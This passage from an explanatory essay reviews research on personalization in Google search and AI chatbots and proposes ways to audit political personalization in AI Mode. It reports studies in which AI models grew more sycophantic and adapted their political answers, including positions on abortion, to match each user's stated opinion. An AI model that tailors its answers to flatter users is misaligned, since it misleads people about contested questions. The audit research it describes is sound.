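Chance probably affects AI answers more than it affected lists of links, because an AI model can write a different answer to the same question each time. In one check by Hannák and colleagues, identical browsers received almost the same links, with an average overlap of 0.998, although the order varied.

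Earlier searches can also distort a comparison. When Hannák and colleagues searched from a Boston address for "hawaii" and then for the clothing chain Urban Outfitters, Google's results included the chain's shops in Hawaii. The effect disappeared after ten minutes, so they waited eleven minutes between searches. That wait wouldn't be enough for AI Mode, which can draw on much older searches and conversations. Researchers would have to delete the history after each question or use a new account.

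The accounts should also contain similar amounts of material. In Jain and colleagues' study of college students, Gemini 2.5 Pro became 9 percentage points more sycophantic even when given synthetic conversations that didn't come from the user. Auditors who compared a full mailbox with an empty one might therefore mistake the effect of extra text for an effect of what it revealed. A better control would be an equally full mailbox with nothing relevant in it.

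### Measuring wording and emphasis

Shared sources are not a good measure of common ground because few people read them. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found in browsing records from March 2025 that only 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview led to a click on a source cited in it. Most people therefore know those sources only through the summary.

Answers can also be similar when their sources differ. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) compared AI overviews from Google and the Chinese search engine Baidu. The sites they cited overlapped little, both between the two companies and between Google's Chinese and English versions. Yet answers to matching questions had median similarity scores between 0.70 and 0.81, where 1 is the maximum. The researchers pooled the sites across questions, so their figures don't show whether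 any pair of similar answers used different sources.

Conversely, the tenant's and the landlord's answers could cite the same eight pages, for an overlap of 1, but emphasize different arguments. A similarity score might not reflect this difference because both answers would discuss the same subject in similar words.

One solution is to measure what share of the words each side gets. Suppose the tenant's answer gives 60% of its words to the benefits of rent control, the twin's gives 55%, and the landlord's gives 30%. The tenant's and landlord's answers differ by 30 percentage points. About 5 of those points could be chance, since the tenant's and twin's answers differ by that much, which leaves about 25 for personalization. Researchers can also record which argument comes first, whether the answer reaches a conclusion, and whether the system declines to take a position.

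### Ordinary Google Search from 2012 to 2020

In 2012 and 2013, Hannák and colleagues paid 200 Americans to run 80 searches each while signed in to their own Google accounts. For every search, the researchers' software sent the same query from two nearly unused accounts. After the researchers allowed for differences between those two accounts' results, 11.7% of the real users' results differed because of personalization.

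The most personalized searches included the names of shops such as Gap and Home Depot, but also "greece" and "human rights". The researchers checked the results by hand and found that most of the personalization was based on location. They then created accounts that differed in one feature at a time and ran 120 searches a day for 30 days. Location and being signed in had a measurable effect, but age, gender and search history did not.

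Krafft and colleagues measured a larger group during the five weeks before Germany's 2017 election. More than 1,500 volunteers installed a browser extension that searched Google for seven parties and nine politicians every four hours and sent the results to the researchers. In the searches for politicians, any two volunteers shared on average between 7.2 and 8.1 links out of about nine. For Angela Merkel, the shared links amount to an overlap of roughly 0.77.

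Searches for parties varied more. Two people who looked up Die Linke, the Left party, shared on average only 4.7 of about eight links, an overlap of roughly 0.42. But many of the differences came from the websites of local party branches. When the researchers removed clearly regional pages, the average number of links that two people didn't share fell from 3.1 to 1.0 for the Greens, but 3.4 remained for the Bavarian CSU.

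The volunteers had no twin accounts, so these differences include chance variation. Krafft and colleagues fairly call them the "scope for personalization", since they are an upper limit on it. Some of the oddest lists probably came from people who had set Google to another language. The researchers concluded that there were no isolated filter bubbles. However, their volunteers weren't a representative sample, and searches for a politician's name mostly return the politician's own pages and well-known news sites. Results for a question about rent control might vary more.

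**The 2020 US election.** A few years later, browsing history did seem to affect results. For *Personalization of Web Search During the 2020 US Elections*, Matter, Hodler and Ladwig (2022) created simulated users with different political views and browsing habits, who all entered the same election queries each day. The users got substantially different results. Google favored local news and websites the user had already visited, but it didn't generally favor sites that shared the user's ideology. A person who reads mostly partisan sites could still get partisan results, because Google favored sites they had visited.

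Other research on political profiles is mixed. *Digital Gatekeeping* (2025) summarizes earlier studies that found no significant effect and more recent ones that found a user's political leaning could influence the results, especially the top news stories.

### What people are shown and what they choose

Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, studied real searches instead of a fixed list of queries. American volunteers installed a browser extension that saved the results pages Google showed them. The data covered 276 people in 2018 and 459 in 2020. The researchers also recorded which results people clicked and which sites they visited overall.

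Each news site has a score from −1, if only Democrats in a large panel of Twitter users shared the site, to 1, if only Republicans did. The table gives the difference between the average scores for strong Republicans and strong Democrats.

| News sites | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Shown in Google's results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Clicked in those results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| Visited anywhere online | 0.206 | 0.134 |

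In 2020, the partisan gap in what Google showed people was small, about the size of the gap between *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times*. Personalization didn't account for all of it, because people typed their own queries. Robertson and colleagues found that query wording and demographic characteristics largely explained the gap. Partisans differed more in what they clicked, and in most cases even more in what they read elsewhere.

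These results are reassuring about the old list of links, but they may not carry over to AI Mode. Google used to show people with opposing views much the same sites, and they chose which to click. An AI answer makes part of that choice for them because it includes some arguments and leaves out others. If AI Mode learned to match each reader's choices, the gap between what people are shown could grow toward the gap between what they used to click. The scores also apply to whole websites, so they can't detect when two summaries use the same newspaper article differently.

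### Conversational search and one-sided questions

People may also search differently when they can talk to the search engine. In an early experiment with AI search, *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024), 115 Americans researched universal health care, federal funding for sanctuary cities or student debt and then wrote a short essay. Some used a conventional search engine, and others used a conversational system based on GPT-4, with or without links to its sources. All three systems drew on the same balanced collection of documents, and the researchers instructed the AI to stay neutral.

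The researchers labeled each query by whether it favored the person's existing opinion. They subtracted the percentage of queries that opposed that opinion from the percentage that supported it, so three supporting queries and two opposing ones would score 20%. The average score was 1.46% with conventional search, 15.00% with the conversational system and 16.15% when that system included links.

Each person made about three and a half queries, so 15% is roughly half a query more on the person's own side. That is a noticeable shift for such a short session, and adding links didn't reduce it.

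People's stated attitudes barely changed, and their essays were no more one-sided. But when they afterward rated their agreement with an article that supported their view and one that opposed it, on a five-point scale, the ratings differed by an average of 0.80 points after conventional search and 1.79 or 1.89 after conversational search. In a second experiment with 213 people, an AI system that openly favored the user's own view made their queries more one-sided.

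The first experiment used no personal data, so its results can't show an effect of Personal Intelligence. They do reveal a limitation of the standard audit, which gives every account the same question. In real life, the tenant and the landlord would probably word the question differently, and that alone could change the answer.

Researchers could separate the effects of wording and personal data by running the tenant's question from the landlord's account and the landlord's question from the tenant's. Wording would be the more important cause if the answers changed mainly with the question, and personal data would be if they changed mainly with the account.

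### Audits of AI Overviews

Several audits of AI Overviews deliberately exclude personalization. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) tested 1,508 queries about baby care and pregnancy without signing in to a Google account. The researchers found that location made no significant difference to which summaries appeared or what they contained. Much of the personalization that Hannák and colleagues found was for shops with local branches, so Google may have had less reason to vary its answers to medical questions by place.

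*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) audited AI product recommendations by repeating each of 117 questions three times on ChatGPT, Gemini and AI Overviews. Every search used a fresh browser profile, with no account and no earlier conversation. Repeating questions this way is a good method to measure how much answers vary by chance. A study of personalization could use that variation as its baseline, but it would also need to ask the same questions from accounts with personal data.

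Even when Google uses no personal data, the older findings about links are a poor guide to AI answers. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) reports that 29.8% of the websites cited in AI Overviews didn't appear on the first page of ordinary results. Two people could therefore see nearly identical links and still read summaries based partly on different sites.

### Chatbots that know something about the user

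Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, asked 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste 13 prompts into the chatbot in their own accounts and return the answers. The researchers compared these with repeated answers from the same models through the developer interface, where the models had no memory of any user.

Nine prompts asked for recommendations, such as films, restaurants or companies. When the researchers asked for five companies without any user history, the models included Tesla 93% of the time and Patagonia 91%. In the users' own accounts, the figures fell to 35% and 37%. Recommendations were more varied in users' accounts for all nine prompts.

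Some of that variety may not come from personalization. A consumer app may give a model instructions that the developer interface doesn't, and no participant was matched with an otherwise identical user. The study also included no political questions. Still, the large drop for Tesla suggests that tests without user histories can make a chatbot's answers look much more uniform than they are in use.

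Wang and colleagues also tried to imitate real users by giving the models short invented profiles. Recommendations tended to vary even more with these profiles than with the real accounts. Experiments with simulated partisans may therefore exaggerate how much answers differ among ordinary people, whose histories are usually less tidy.

In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) used ChatGPT's memory or custom instructions to give it statements about gun rights, abortion, vaccination and diversity programs that matched the views of Republican or Democratic voters. They then asked eight questions about other subjects in new conversations. Answers for the Republican profile mentioned "economy" and "local" more often, while those for the Democratic profile mentioned "democracy" and "global" more often.

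With only eight questions, chance could account for some of these differences. During preparation, repeating the statements ten times didn't get ChatGPT to save them, so the researchers had to discuss the subjects with it. It took eight messages before ChatGPT saved a view on abortion. Anyone auditing AI Mode would similarly need to check that it had used a planted email, because an unchanged answer might only mean that AI Mode never found the email.

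The students in the study by Jain and colleagues judged political explanations written with and without their conversation history. About half the time, they thought the two versions reflected their views to different degrees. Asking readers can reveal changes in tone that a count of sources would miss, but readers may also mistake slant for neutrality.

### The same political question from different users

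*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) is the largest of these political tests, with 7,500 conversations across six AI systems. A scripted user chatted about a topic and revealed a randomly assigned opinion, then asked a direct question, such as whether abortion should be legal, and pressed twice more for an answer. Each combination of system, topic and opinion had 50 conversations, so chance differences between answers could average out.

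Two AI models scored the answers on abortion from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). They agreed on 93.9% of answers, and a human check of 700 classifications supported the scores reasonably well. An answer that described both sides without endorsing a view counted as a refusal. The table shows how the average score varied between users with different opinions.

| System | Refusals | Lowest and highest average score |
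|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 7% | 4.82 to 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 to 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 to 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 85% | 0.07 to 4.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 92% | Moderate when it answered |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | 100% | No scores |

GPT-5.5 provides the clearest evidence that users with different views can get different political answers, because it almost always took a position. Strong liberals were told that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases, while strong conservatives were given a compromise. The wide ranges for DeepSeek and Grok are based on far fewer answers.

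Averages would have hidden some of these differences, because a system that gives liberals a 10 and conservatives a 0 has the same average as one that gives everybody a 5. Systems can also refuse to take a position more often with some users than with others. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and only 3% of its answers to everyone else.

Personalization also depended on the topic. All six systems adapted to the user's opinion of pineapple on pizza, but on settled questions such as climate change and Nazism, five of them kept the same position for every user. Gemma, Google's open model, refused every question about abortion, but its answers about pineapple on pizza differed by about seven and a half points out of ten between people who disliked it and people who liked it, so the refusals were not due to an inability to adapt. A developer can apparently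 give everyone similar political answers while still personalizing harmless ones.

AI Mode runs on Gemini models and searches the web, so Gemma's refusals don't show how AI Mode would answer. Timoneda found that Grok 3 adapted its abortion answers to both liberal and conservative users, while Grok 4.3 still adapted them to conservatives but no longer to liberals. AI Mode's answers could change in a similar way when Google replaces its default model, so one good test result wouldn't stay reliable for long.

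### Testing answers that use mail and photos

The marketing agency's experiment with planted emails tested Personal Intelligence in AI Mode directly, but only on product recommendations. None of the political studies above used connected Gmail, Photos or Calendar accounts.

These findings could overstate the effect in AI Mode. Timoneda's users stated their opinions in the same conversation, whereas AI Mode would have to find a clue in old mail and might not search for one. AI Mode also bases its answers on web pages, which could make them more similar from person to person. But the findings could also understate the effect, because years of mail may reveal more about a person than a few lines of chat.

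A direct test of political answers wouldn't have to be very large. Researchers could set up six new accounts in three pairs of twins. One pair would receive newsletters from a tenants' group, another from a landlords' association, and the third only unrelated mail of the same length. Asking 50 civic questions five times from each account would produce 6 × 50 × 5 = 1,500 answers, fewer than the marketing agency collected. The steps would be:

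1. Connect the same apps in all six accounts, and keep their age, location and settings the same.
2. Ask each question from every account at the same moment, and delete the history before the next one.
3. Check which answers cite a planted email, without assuming that the others ignored the mail.
4. Compare the sources, arguments, emphasis and refusals, and subtract the differences between twins.
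5. Repeat the questions with the apps disconnected.

Photos would need a separate test. Researchers could use pictures of a tenants' march for one pair and of a landlords' conference for another.

AI could do much of the work of creating realistic users. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes simulated users with an age, a city, a level of education and one of nine American political types. Similar agents could write plausible emails and follow-up questions. Tests with invented mailboxes would show how much AI Mode's political answers can vary, but they wouldn't show how much the answers actually vary for real people.

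To measure how far personalized answers differ from person to person, researchers need access to real accounts or reliable information about them. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a study of ChatGPT's memory, describes learning what a platform knows about its users as a central challenge for this kind of research.

Volunteers who have already connected their apps could provide some of the access by installing a browser extension like the one used in Germany. The extension could ask a set of civic questions from each volunteer's account, twice with personalization and twice without, so that each volunteer serves as their own control. To protect people who have written to the volunteers, it could score the answers on the volunteer's computer and send back only the scores and the public web links. The volunteers might still differ from other users, as they may have in Germany.

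Google could get a more representative result with much less effort by taking a random sample of civic questions from users with connected apps, generating answers with and without the personal data, and publishing the average differences. It would also need to run some questions twice under the same conditions to measure how much answers vary by chance. Publishing the share of political answers that used mail or photos at all would be just as useful, because differences between mailboxes matter much less if that share is tiny.

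Outsiders would still need a way to check Google's figures. Wang and colleagues ask AI companies to give researchers anonymized user profiles, or synthetic ones that resemble them, and to explain how personalization works. For AI Mode, Google could provide a standard set of synthetic mailboxes and let researchers run the same questions against them whenever it changes the default model.
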